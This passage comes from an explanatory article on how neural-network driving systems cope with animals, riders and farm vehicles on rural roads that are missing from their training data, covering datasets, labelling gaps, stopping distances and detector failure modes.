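# Can neural-network driving systems handle animals and road users they were not trained on? Generalisation on rural roads

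## How learned driving systems work and what rural roads demand of them

An automated driving system uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle for some or all of a journey. In most current systems, neural networks do much of this work. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a large body of recorded examples.

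Most of those recordings come from roads that companies and research groups drive often. On a country lane, a car may meet a deer, a loose cow, a horse rider or a tractor that is unseen, meaning absent from the driving data used to train the system. It may still have appeared in the general photographs that some networks learn from first. Whether the car copes depends on what the network learned, which part of the system has to react, and how far away the obstacle is when it does.

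### Learning from recorded driving

Each training example pairs an input x, such as a camera image, with a correct answer y, such as a box around every vehicle in the image or the path that a human driver took. The network computes its own answer f(x), and a loss function ℓ measures how far that answer lies from y. Training lowers the average loss over all N examples:

average loss = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

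The procedure calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower this average. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that improves the average, and repeats both steps many times.

Averaging the loss over all frames gives rare things little influence on training. Suppose that 20 frames in a million contain a deer, and that the network's loss on each is a hundred times its loss on a typical frame. Those 20 frames then account for about 0.2% of the total loss, so correcting the errors on them would barely lower the average. Engineers can show the network the rare frames more often or give them extra weight, but only if they have such frames.

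The training distribution is the mix of scenes, objects and behaviours from which the training examples came. The examples constrain the network's output fairly tightly for inputs from this distribution, but for other inputs the output depends on how they resemble the examples. A network trained on cows and dogs may well produce a sensible output for a goat, but the training procedure does not guarantee it.

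When a network learns to drive, the correct answers it trains on usually come from people. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names two main approaches: imitation learning, in which the network copies recorded drivers, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. A network that learns by imitation also copies the drivers' bad habits, and it has no examples of situations they didn't meet. Reinforcement learning mostly takes place in simulators, so the network learns nothing about livestock there unless the simulator includes them.

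### From one frame to a planned path

When a car travelling at 100 km/h on an unlit road approaches a deer standing in its lane, its cameras capture a frame, and on some vehicles radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) add their own readings. How the driving system uses this data depends on its design.

The older design is a chain of separate stages. A perception network turns camera images into a list of objects, each with a class, position, size and confidence score, and software discards those that score below a threshold. A tracker matches each object with its appearance in earlier frames to calculate its speed and direction. A prediction stage then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner compares candidate paths, penalises those that come too close to a predicted position, and passes the best one to the controller that operates the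 brakes and steering. If the perception stage misses or discards a deer, the later stages can all work correctly and still plan a path as if the deer were not there.

With separate stages, engineers can develop and inspect each one on its own. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists three drawbacks: errors accumulate from stage to stage, the stages have inconsistent objectives, and the design scales poorly to the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each rare but together make up a real share of driving risk. For instance, a perception team may tune its network for the average quality of its boxes, although missing one animal in the lane matters far more than slightly misplacing fifty boxes around parked cars.

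An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one network, trained as a whole to turn sensor input into a planned path. The network need not sort objects into a fixed list of classes, so it won't necessarily miss the deer because the list lacks one. But engineers have no single place to check whether it detected the deer. The network has to learn from training how an animal should affect the path, and it may learn this poorly if the recorded drivers seldom braked for animals. Many end-to-end models are hybrids. According to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, several also learn auxiliary tasks such as object detection, depth estimation and predicting which space will be occupied, which makes them easier to interpret and more robust.

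Two newer families of driving system start from networks already trained on something other than driving. A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a network pretrained on images and text. *BLUE* (2026) explains in its survey of the field that many of these models generate a description of the scene or a chain of reasoning before they produce a path. This pretraining is attractive for rural driving because millions of captioned photographs include deer, llamas and hay wagons, even if the driving data do not.

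A world-action model (WAM) builds on a network pretrained to generate video. It is one of a wider group of world models, which predict how a scene will evolve. *LWDrive* (2026) points out that such prediction gives dense supervision, because the frames that follow supply a target for every pixel, while a recorded path supplies only a few numbers per clip. *SUV* (2026) applies the same idea by treating future-scene understanding as a video-generation problem. The hope is that a network that can continue a video of a leaping animal can also estimate where the animal will land.

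### Four kinds of novelty

"Unfamiliar" covers several different problems, and a system can solve one of them and fail at the next.

The mildest case is a known animal against a new background. Suppose every cow in the training data stood on grass in daylight, and the car now meets one lying on wet tarmac at night. The network may have learned to use grass as part of the evidence for "cow". In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) conclude that the difficulty of known objects in unusual places depends on the model as much as on the scene. The cow on the road is like an unknown object for a network that relies on location, but not for one that ignores location.

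A new species is a harder test, as Volvo found in Australia about a decade ago with technology older than any of the models above. The World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* reports that Volvo had designed its large-animal detection around moose and similar animals, and that the software struggled with kangaroos. Kangaroos are smaller than moose and move more erratically, so both their size and their movement were new to the system.

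A familiar road user can also move in an unfamiliar way. A horse that has walked steadily along the verge for ten seconds may shy sideways at a flapping plastic bag. A tractor may swing out to the right because its driver needs room to turn left through a gate. In both cases, the system has detected and classified the road user correctly, but its prediction stage may fail because it has learned how horses and tractors usually move.

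Finally, a situation may call for a manoeuvre that is rare in the training data, even when everything in view is familiar and moving normally. Passing a horse on a British lane is one example. West Yorkshire Combined Authority's *Drivers asked to go wide and slow near horses* (2026) tells drivers to leave at least 2 metres and keep to 10 mph (16 km/h) or below. A car about 2 m wide, a gap of 2 m and a horse about 1 m wide need some 5 m of road. Many lanes are narrower than that, so the right plan is to follow at walking pace, possibly for minutes, until the rider finds a gateway. The drivers recorded in training data may set a poor example here. According to the British Horse Society's *Dead Slow campaign marks ten years*, passing too closely accounts for about 81% of the road incidents reported to the society between 2016 and 2025. Reported incidents are not a sample of ordinary passes,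 but they show that human drivers commonly make this mistake.

Schmidt and colleagues also offer a formal definition. Let P be the distribution of inputs and labels in the training data. A new observation x with true label y is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, meaning that the training data contain almost nothing like it. They call the case semantic when the label is missing from the training data and only part of the image is unusual, as with a new species. They call it covariate when the label is known but the whole image looks different, as in fog. Whether a scene is a corner case therefore depends on the training data, so fog stops being one once the data include it. The definition applies only to single images, though, and Schmidt and colleagues leave events that unfold over time, such as the shying horse and the slow pass, to future work.

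### Rural roads and the people and animals on them

More people die on rural roads than on busier roads. NFU Mutual's *Rural Road Safety Factsheet*, from a British insurer with many farming customers, reports 956 deaths on rural roads in 2024, against 555 on urban roads and 89 on motorways. Rural roads also have a higher death rate per mile. Agriland's *Nearly 10,000 deaths on rural roads in last decade* gives 6.3 deaths per billion miles, compared with 4.7 on urban roads and 1.3 on motorways. In Germany, too, most road deaths in 2025 occurred outside built-up areas, although 74% of accidents happened inside them. The reasons given by the federal statistics office, as reported in wallstreet-online's *Acht Menschen sterben im Schnitt pro Tag im Straßenverkehr*, include higher speeds, no barrier against oncoming traffic and poor opportunities to overtake.

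The motorway figure matters because motorways are even faster, but they are also fenced and divided, and they keep out walkers, horses and most farm vehicles. Country roads combine near-motorway speeds with nearly everything that motorways exclude. Many have no pavement, so people walk in the carriageway. NFU Mutual puts pedestrian deaths on British rural roads at 110 in 2023. FarmingUK's *Rural roads claim far more lives than urban* describes narrow lanes and blind bends that drivers share with heavy machinery and livestock. A car travelling at 100 km/h closes a 100 m gap to a tractor doing 30 km/h in about five seconds.

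Rural roads also carry horses, which can take fright. The British Horse Society logged 2,810 road incidents in 2025, in which 59 horses died and 86 people were injured. Horse-drawn vehicles use the same roads, though few statistics count them separately. *Dead or dead slow*, by the British road safety charity Brake, lists carriage drivers alongside riders as vulnerable road users.

Collisions with wild animals are common in the United States. State Farm estimated that drivers made more than 1.6 million animal collision claims across the insurance industry in the year to June 2026, and that a driver had a 1 in 145 chance of hitting an animal (CollisionWeek, *State Farm Paid $1.9 Billion in Animal Collision Claims*, 2026). Deer accounted for more than 1.1 million of the 1.7 million claims it estimated for the year before (State Farm, 2025). Deaths are far less common. The US Insurance Institute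 for Highway Safety counted 210 deaths in 2024 and 234 in 2023 in crashes that began with an animal strike (IIHS, *Fatality Facts 2024 Collisions with fixed objects and animals*, 2026).

German insurers recorded about 276,000 wildlife accidents in 2025, at a cost of 1.2 billion euros, according to the news agency dpa-AFX in *Wildunfälle verursachen Milliarden-Schaden an Autos*. Such accidents killed 8 people in 2024 and injure around 2,800 drivers a year, according to *Rural roads* by UDV, the insurers' accident research institute. In Sweden, which has about an eighth of Germany's population, volunteer hunters dealt with some 74,600 wildlife accidents in 2025, according to Svenska Jägareförbundet's *Återrapportering 2025 Vilt och trafik*. The two countries' totals are not strictly comparable, because the German figure is based on estimated claims for all animals and the Swedish figure on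 call-outs to search for injured game.

The American figures come to roughly one death for every 8,000 claims. Consumer Reports' *How to Avoid Collisions With Deer This Fall* notes that motorcyclists make up more than half of those killed, so the ratio for people inside cars is lower still. People in a car usually survive hitting a deer but may not survive swerving into a tree or an oncoming lorry, so Consumer Reports advises drivers to brake in a straight line in most cases. One Australian driver in five would swerve, according to CollisionWeek's *Australia's AAMI Reports More Than 24,000 Animal Collision Claims in 2025* (2026), and a planner trained on human driving may learn some of that habit. It also helps to identify the animal, since a deer in the lane calls for hard braking and a ridden horse for a slow, wide pass.

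UDV compared six stretches of road with 37 control stretches and found that none of the usual roadside measures (scent fences, reflectors, cut-back hedges, warning signs) effectively reduced wildlife accidents over the long term. Avoiding these accidents therefore still depends mostly on the driver, whether that is a person or an automated system.

### Stopping distance in the dark

UDV found that most wildlife accidents happen between 5 and 8 in the morning and between 5 in the afternoon and midnight, and for much of the year those hours are dark. How far ahead the system must detect an animal follows from simple mechanics. A car at speed v travels v·t during a delay of t seconds, then needs v²/(2a) to stop at a constant deceleration a:

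stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

We assume a delay of 0.5 s for processing, confirmation over several frames and the build-up of brake pressure, and a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 5.6 m | 7.7 m | 13.3 m |
| 60 km/h | 8.3 m | 17.4 m | 25.7 m |
| 80 km/h | 11.1 m | 30.9 m | 42.0 m |
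| 100 km/h | 13.9 m | 48.2 m | 62.1 m |

Going from 40 to 100 km/h multiplies the speed by 2.5 and the stopping distance by nearly 5, because the braking part of that distance grows with the square of the speed.

Dipped headlights show a dark, unreflective animal at very roughly 40 to 60 m, though this varies a good deal with the lamps, their aim and the animal's coat, and the best modern lamps do better. A car travelling at 40 km/h can stop well within that distance, but at 100 km/h it needs 62 m, which is at or beyond the edge of the light. If a camera first detects a deer at 50 m, a car travelling at 100 km/h will still be doing about 50 km/h when it reaches the animal, even if every part of the system works as intended. To stop within 50 m, it would have to travel at no more than about 88 km/h.

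Main beam extends the view when no other traffic is near, and some sensors do not need visible light. Schneider, Mantz and colleagues (2026) developed a wildlife detection system that uses radar and infrared cameras, for use at night and in fog, in *Recognising wild animals on roads*. A manufacturer can also exclude fast unlit roads from the driving system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it designs the system for.

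If a deer leaps from a hedge 30 m ahead of a car at 100 km/h, the car will hit it at about 80 km/h whatever the software does, so it would be unfair to blame the training data. Unfamiliarity matters when the car has enough room to stop or slow down substantially, because late detection uses up some of that room. If a network that processes ten frames a second needs five extra frames before its confidence in an unfamiliar shape passes the threshold, the delay doubles from half a second to one second, and the stopping distance from 100 km/h grows from 62 to 76 m.

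## What driving datasets contain and what they leave out

A car has less distance to brake if its network is slow to respond to an unfamiliar object, so it matters which objects the training data contain. A detector has no labelled cows to learn from if the recording cars never passed one, or if the cows in the images have no label of their own. An end-to-end driving model can still learn something from an unlabelled cow if the driver in the recording slowed down for it.

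### Where the recordings come from

Most of the well-known public datasets come from cities, some of them by design. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, set out to capture dense inner-city traffic. They drove in spring, summer and autumn, and avoided heavy rain and snow. BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam footage, has no scene type that fits a farm lane. Its six types, according to *Deep Transfer Learning for Intelligent Vehicle Perception* (2023), are city streets, residential areas, highways, tunnels, car parks and petrol stations.

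| Dataset | Place | Amount | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German | 25,000 labelled images | Inner-city streets |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 5.5 hours | City |
| Waymo Open | Six US cities | 11.3 hours | City and suburb |
| BDD100K | United States | 100,000 images | Six scene types, none rural |
| Zenseact Open | 14 European countries | 100,000 images | City streets to country roads |
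| IDD-X (part of the India Driving Dataset family) | Hyderabad region | 85 hours | Urban, rural and motorway |
| PhysicalAI-AV | 25 countries | About 1,700 hours | Varied |

The IDD-X figures come from *CROWD* (2026), which compares dashcam collections. *ReDrive* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV contains 306,152 clips of 20 seconds from more than 2,500 cities.

Hours of driving are a poor guide to variety, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. In *Zenseact Open Dataset*, Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023) instead measure the total area covered by circles of 75 m radius around every position with a labelled frame. By this measure, nuScenes covers 5 km², the same as a single road 33 km long. Waymo Open covers 76 km², and Zenseact Open covers 705 km² with a quarter as many labelled frames. Zenseact Open covers more because its creators picked single frames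 from all over Europe, including snowy country roads in northern Sweden, while the other two datasets consist mostly of long runs of labelled video.

A few smaller datasets concentrate on country roads or rough ground. Zenseact's *VAMLAV Dataset* comes from a 5.7 km rural road on a test track, with sections for 70 and 90 km/h. Min, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, gathered 57,808 frames across China, 14% of them in rural areas and 23% in darkness. Their 145 sequences cover about 100 m each, or some 14.5 km in total. Only 12.4% of Brazil's road network is paved, and Alves Ferreira Neto (2022), in *Visual-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning*, collected almost 12,000 images of unpaved roads and of a track that imitates an open-pit mine. These datasets add mud, dust and missing lane markings, which city data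 lack. They mainly teach a network where the ground is drivable. Min and colleagues, for instance, label safe road, boundary zones, puddles, rocks, vehicles and pedestrians.

### Which animals, riders and farm vehicles have labels

Cityscapes has 30 classes, and none of them is specifically for animals. Cordts and colleagues put animals in a class called "dynamic", along with movable bins, luggage and chairs. This class is in the "void" group, whose pixels the benchmark ignores when scoring a network, so a network loses no points for labelling a cow as road. The "rider" class includes people on horses, cyclists, motorcyclists and wheelchair users. By these definitions, a person on a horse gets the same label as a cyclist, and the horse would count as void.

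*CAR* (2021) counts 27,155 cars, 17,994 people and 1,807 riders among the Cityscapes labels, with no separate count for riders on horseback. It also regroups the labels into its own categories, and no entry in its animal row is higher than two.

nuImages, a companion to nuScenes, has 93,000 images and up to 23 classes. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts about 332,600 vehicles and 165,600 people in its training and validation images. The set does have a class for animals, but *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) removed it before training because animals appear so seldom. The nearest class to a tractor is probably "construction vehicle", with about 6,100 labels against some 250,000 for cars. The ten classes that researchers normally use for nuScenes itself leave out animals too,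 as do the ten in BDD100K. Waymo Open's standard boxes cover vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs.

Dropping a class with very few examples is statistically sensible, because an accuracy figure based on a few dozen animals would be mostly noise. But researchers then average accuracy over the remaining classes, so the result does not measure accuracy on animals.

Zenseact Open and the India Driving Dataset do label animals, but Zenseact Open gives a dog and a moose the same label, although a car should react to them differently. Alibeigi and colleagues note that vehicles are orders of magnitude more common than animals. Even a labelled class can be nearly useless if it has few examples. When they trained a standard 3D detector, it found cars consistently, but nearly half of all classes had an average precision below 10%. Accuracy on traffic signs also fell, from 93.4% on the ten most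 common kinds to 65.4% on the ten least common.

Labelling a single Cityscapes image finely by hand took more than an hour and a half, which is too slow for 1,700 hours of video. *Foundation4D* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes how software generates the 3D boxes and their classes in PhysicalAI-AV. This makes large labelled datasets possible, but the software relies on trained networks, which may overlook an unusual animal for the same reasons that a car's driving system would.

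### What companies disclose about their own data

Companies hold far more data than they release. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched one recent batch of Waymo's driving logs covering 6,391,012 miles. Even at an average of 60 mph, that is more than 100,000 hours of driving, about 60 times as much as PhysicalAI-AV. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes a private NVIDIA set of about 3.1 million 20-second clips, or roughly 17,000 hours. NVIDIA's engineers chose these clips from a larger store to match a target mix of conditions that included rural roads, fog, snow and night.

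Most other disclosures also list road types without giving the amount of each. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) lists urban and rural roads, highways, underground garages and car parks among the places where Xiaomi's own fleet records. Some private data are becoming public. NATIX supplied 5,500 hours of footage from 28 countries for *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) and is releasing it in stages, with a first target of more than 2,000 hours.

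Foundation4D breaks down three internal NVIDIA training sets by type of scene, with rural shares of 7.6%, 16.5% and 6.9%. Together the sets hold about 204,000 clips and 695 hours of driving. Ignoring some overlap between the sets, rural scenes make up around 11% of the clips, or some 74 hours. In Britain, rural roads account for about 60% of road deaths. The comparison is rough because the countries and definitions differ, but it suggests that these training sets underrepresent rural roads relative to their risk.

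An hour of rural driving may not include any animals. Someone who drives an hour a day would take less than two years to drive 695 hours. At State Farm's rate of 1 in 145 drivers a year, that person would have a little over a 1% chance of hitting an animal in that time. Sightings and near misses are much more common than collisions, and a network can learn a good deal from them. Still, a dataset of this size will contain few animals unless someone deliberately collects footage of them.

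### Searching millions of miles for rare events

Waymo did go looking. Its WOD-E2E dataset consists of 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, which Xu and colleagues selected for rare and difficult situations. (They give the total as about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of that length would come to 22.) The selection had several steps:

1. Software applied rules to the logs, using the labels that Waymo's own systems had generated for objects, tracks, maps and predicted movements. The rules looked for events such as a cyclist losing control or an animal on the road.
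2. For some unusual objects, the researchers had Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, search the database.
3. Human reviewers checked the results and kept about 30%.

The automated search picked out 6,888 of the 6.39 million miles in the batch, or 0.1%. Human review reduced this to about 0.03%, or some 2,000 miles.

That figure covers all long-tail situations, including roadworks, crowded junctions and emergency vehicles. Animals fall into a cluster named "Foreign Object Debris", along with furniture, large boxes, broken glass and flooded roads. It is one of the three largest of the 11 clusters, but its size doesn't show how many segments contain an animal. The dataset also contains little rural driving. *HERMES* (2026), which adds labels to the data, describes the segments as urban and suburban, and most come from three cities that Waymo doesn't name.

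The search method can also miss animals. A rule about animals on the road can only select a segment if Waymo's software detected the animal. If the software missed a goat and the car drove past it without incident, the segment would probably be left out of the dataset. The Gemini search reduces this problem, but someone has to think to search for goats. The animals hardest to detect are therefore likely to be under-represented, even in a dataset made for rare events.

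WOD-E2E also includes human judgements of how to drive, which matters because several responses to an animal may be acceptable. For each validation segment, raters find the moment when the hazard becomes visible. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths from that point, and the raters choose three and score them from 0 to 10. They deduct 2 points for each fault of safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or poor progress. A driving model's own path then earns a Rater Feedback Score according to its distance from the rated paths, measured 3 and 5 seconds ahead:

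score = s · 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' score for a path, and d is the model's deviation from that path divided by the permitted deviation, using the larger of the lengthwise and sideways values. At 40 km/h or more, the permitted deviation after 3 seconds is 4 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways. The calculation uses the rated path that gives the best result, averages the results at the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

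Suppose the best path brakes for a cow and scores 10, and the model's path is 6 m further along after 3 seconds. Then d is 1.5, and the formula gives 10 · 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. If the 5-second result is no better and no other rated path is close, the final score is 4. A path that hits the cow can also score 4, as can one that stops needlessly far away. The published models average between about 7.5 and 8, but one can't tell from such an average how many animals a model would have hit.

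Training on such rare scenes helped only slightly in one of Waymo's own tests. Xu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the WOD-E2E training segments raised a baseline model's score from 7.14 to 7.22. The 2,037 training segments are spread over 11 clusters, so any one kind of animal can have appeared in only a few of them.

### Rarity depends on place

The animals classed as rare under Waymo's rules are rare on the roads where Waymo drives. A cow lying in the middle of the road is an edge case in the United States but an everyday hazard in India, as Ackerman notes in *A Cow-llision Alert System for Driving in India*. Animals, most often dogs or cows, caused about 6% of accidents in one rural Indian region. Two researchers at Gujarat Technological University responded by training a detector on 900 images of cows. It recognised single cows in video about 80% of the time, using methods that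 neural networks have since surpassed. The images came from public collections of animal pictures, so the researchers could start without driving data.

Saudi Arabia has the same problem with camels. A camel's legs are so long that its body is above the bonnet of an ordinary car, at about windscreen height. Its outline would be unfamiliar to a system that had learned about large animals from cows, and hitting a camel would be more dangerous for the people in the car than hitting a cow.

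Lists of difficult scenarios tend not to show this dependence on place and purpose. Schmidt and colleagues point to a published list that counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. A label such as "rare animal" also means little unless the region is named. Moose, for example, may appear hundreds of times in a Swedish dataset and never in an Indian one.

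### Estimating how often something new will turn up

A dataset can give some indication of what it lacks. The Good-Turing estimate, which the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, uses the types that appear exactly once. Let N be the number of encounters in the data, and N₁ the number of types seen exactly once. Then:

chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ N₁/N

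To see why, suppose we remove one of the N encounters from the dataset at random. Its type is missing from the remaining encounters only if it appeared exactly once in the dataset. This is true of N₁ of the N encounters, so the chance of picking one of them is N₁/N. The next real encounter is a nearly identical case, because it is also one draw compared with many earlier ones.

Suppose a company has logged 10,000 encounters with animals and unusual road users, and 60 types appear exactly once, such as a llama, a pony and trap, and a loose ostrich. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be with a type missing from the data is 60/10,000, or 0.6%. That is around six of the next 1,000 encounters. The estimate is the same whether the dataset has 500 deer or 5,000, as long as the total number of encounters and the number of types seen once do not change.

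When many types are rare, more data helps only a little. If the company doubles its log to 20,000 encounters and now has 100 types that appear once, the estimate falls only from 0.6% to 0.5%. Many of the types that had appeared once have now appeared twice, but newly seen types have taken their place.

The result also depends on how engineers classify and count animals. If the labels put every animal into one class, N₁ will be close to zero and the data will look complete. If they separate a standing cow from a lying one, and day from night, N₁ will be much larger. Engineers should choose types that a network might plausibly confuse or miss, which takes judgement. They should also count a herd as one encounter, since 40 cows crossing together are not 40 independent samples. A type that appears once counts as seen, although a single example is hardly enough to learn from, so 0.6% underestimates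 how often the network will meet something it has not learned to handle.

The estimate fails when the car moves to a region with a different mix of types. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of encounters in the original region and qᵢ in the new one, then N₁/N estimates the sum of pᵢ over all unseen types, but the car's exposure to those types in the new region is the sum of qᵢ. Data from the original region do not constrain qᵢ, however much the company collects. If camels make up 5% of encounters in the new region and the company has never recorded one, at least 5% of encounters there will be of an unseen type, more than eight times the estimate.

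A fleet-wide average can also hide the problem. Suppose 10% of the fleet's encounters are in the new region and the rest are at home. The overall rate of unseen types is 0.9 · 0.6% + 0.1 · 5%, or about 1%. That looks tolerable, even though cars in the new region meet an unseen type in one encounter out of 20.

To remedy this, the company can first drive in the new region with a human at the wheel, log the encounters, and count the types that appear exactly once in the new log and never in the old one. If there are 20 such types in 500 encounters, the chance that the next encounter there is of a type in neither log is about 4%. Collecting 500 encounters on Indian country roads takes far less driving than demonstrating that the system is safe there.

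## How a trained detector treats an animal it has never seen

A closed-set detector can assign only the object classes that engineers listed before training. If the list contains pedestrians, vehicles and cyclists but no deer, the detector will either mislabel a deer in the road as one of these or treat it as background, the category for everything not on the list.

### From an image to a labelled box

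Girshick (2015), in *Fast R-CNN*, set out a design that many later detectors adapted. It processes an image in four steps:

1. The network converts the image into a grid of features. Each cell of the grid holds several hundred numbers that describe patterns in the surrounding patch of the image, such as edges, textures and parts of shapes.
2. An algorithm proposes candidate boxes, typically about 2,000 per image, that might contain an object.
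3. For each box, the network uses the features inside it to compute one score for every class on the list and one for background. It also corrects the position and size of the box.
4. Software turns the scores into probabilities, discards boxes in which no object class reaches a confidence threshold, and removes duplicates.

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If zₖ is the score for class k, then

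pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes and background. Suppose a box around a deer receives these scores:

| Class | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1.0 | 2.72 | 22% |
| Vehicle | 0.2 | 1.22 | 10% |
| Cyclist | 0.1 | 1.11 | 9% |
| Background | 2.0 | 7.39 | 59% |

The detector's most probable object class for the deer is pedestrian, at 22%. If the confidence threshold is 30%, the software discards the bounding box, and the planner receives no object where the deer is standing.

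Softmax always divides 100% among the available options, however badly they all fit. If the background score were 0.5 instead of 2.0, the probability of a pedestrian would rise to 41% and the system would report one, although the pedestrian score is still 1.0. A high probability therefore shows only that the other options fit worse, and the object may still look little like a pedestrian. Many newer detectors compute a separate probability for each class and have no background score. They treat a deer as background if every class gets a low probability.

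Engineers could keep this deer by lowering the threshold to 20%. But Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) explain in *FindMeIfYouCan* that engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy on test images of the known classes, so unfamiliar animals don't affect the choice. A lower threshold also lets through more false objects. At 2,000 candidate boxes per image and ten images a second, the detector scores 20,000 boxes a second. If one in a thousand of them wrongly passed the lower threshold, the planner would receive 20 false objects every second.

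### How training turns animals into background

During training, Girshick's procedure assigns each candidate box a correct class by measuring how well the box matches the labelled boxes in the image. The measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A candidate that scores at least 0.5 against a labelled object takes that object's class. A candidate whose best score is between 0.1 and 0.5 counts as background. Each image supplies 64 boxes for training, 16 with objects and 48 of background.

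The procedure compares candidate boxes with labels, so it can use an unlabelled animal as a background example. The lower overlap limit of 0.1 keeps a deer standing alone in a field out of these examples, because a box around it overlaps no label. Many later detectors have no such limit. In the one-stage detector of *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022), the classification layer learns from every pixel of the image, including those of unlabelled objects.

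The loss for a box is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the answer treated as correct. Training moves each score in proportion to the difference between its target (1 for that answer, 0 for the rest) and its current probability. If the deer in the table is treated as background, the update raises the background score in proportion to 0.41 and lowers the pedestrian, vehicle and cyclist scores in proportion to 0.22, 0.10 and 0.09. The network is then slightly more likely to classify the next deer as background.

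Missing labels are common. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) points out that many objects have no label even in COCO, a densely labelled collection of everyday photographs. Engineers can also create missing labels by dropping a rare animal class but keeping its images, which may train the detector to treat those animals as background.

A detector has never learned to reject an animal that appears nowhere in its training data, but it may well still classify the animal as background. Background is by far the most varied category, with hedges, walls, hay bales and shadows, so an unfamiliar brown shape beside a hedge may fit the background category better than any object class.

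### Missed, mislabelled or discarded

A closed-set detector can fail on an unfamiliar animal in three ways. It may produce no candidate box around the animal, produce one that scores below the threshold, or report the animal under a wrong label. Lowering the threshold helps only if the detector has produced a box. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) notes that a system cannot identify an unknown object in a region it never proposed.

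A wrong label is often the least harmful of these failures. A planner that brakes for pedestrians will probably also brake for a deer labelled as a pedestrian, although the prediction stage may underestimate its speed by assuming a walking pace. If the deer is labelled as a traffic sign, the system may treat it as stationary.

Montoya and colleagues took a Faster R-CNN detector trained on BDD100K dashcam images and ran it on photographs chosen to show objects it had not been trained to detect. It reported no objects in 45% of the photographs from COCO and 59% of those from Open Images. These are everyday photographs, so the rates on country roads could be quite different. When a detector does report an object, it can still be wrong. In one example from Montoya and colleagues, a detector wrongly reported a car and missed the camels in the picture.

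An unfamiliar object that resembles a known class is easier to find but also easier to mislabel. The same researchers took detectors trained on Pascal VOC, whose 20 classes include horses, cows and dogs, and tested them on look-alikes, such as zebras, foxes and bears, and on less similar objects. With added software that tries to flag unknown objects, the detectors correctly found and flagged about 14% of the look-alikes. For detectors trained on BDD100K and tested on objects unlike any of its classes, the figure was between 3% and 9%, depending on the flagging method. The comparison isn't clean, because the training images and class lists also differ, but it suggests that a detector with a horse class is more likely to find a donkey than one with no animal classes, even if it then labels the donkey a horse.

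Results on street scenes are similar. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) trained a closed-set detector on the road users in nuImages and ran it on three image sets containing unusual objects on or near roads.

| Test set | Unusual objects | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 (25.5%) | 144 |
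| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 (28.7%) | 3,932 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 (60.9%) | 6,772 |

The scoring ignored class names, so a sheep labelled as a pedestrian counted as found. Even with this lenient scoring, the detector missed about three-quarters of the objects in RoadObstacle, which contains small, distant obstacles seen from a forward-facing camera. It found a larger share of the objects in RoadAnomaly, but raised 15 false alarms for each one it found. Some of these were probably ordinary cars and people, because the scoring treated every box as a report of an unusual object. Ilyas and colleagues describe such misses as silent because the later stages receive no box and no sign that anything is missing. Anomaly segmentation and open-vocabulary detection are attempts to avoid this dependence on a fixed list of classes.

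Detectors are much better at finding animals they were trained on. Gupta, Chand and Kavati (2020), in *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a detector trained on COCO, which has classes for cows and dogs. It found 83% of the cows and 86% of the dogs in dashcam videos from several countries, even though COCO is not a driving dataset. The paper's list of animal classes also includes elephants, zebras and giraffes, but not deer, moose, kangaroos or camels.

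A detector may not need many images to learn a new class. In *Spot-the-Camel*, AlNujaidi, AlHabib and AlOdhieb (2023) fine-tuned (further trained) five COCO-trained detectors using a collection of 250 camel images. Faster R-CNN reached an average precision of about 80%, but the researchers do not explain how they separated test images from training images. This matters because a detector may recognise camels only in scenes like those in its camel training images.

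### Eight Canadian species against new backgrounds

*Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (Singh, Pietrasik and colleagues, 2020) covers the development of animal detectors for an autonomous patrol vehicle at Edmonton's airport and an Alberta highway bus with side-mounted cameras to warn the driver. The researchers wanted to detect bears, bison, cows, coyotes, deer, elk, horses and moose. However, most of the available footage showed the animals in natural surroundings, not beside runways and highways.

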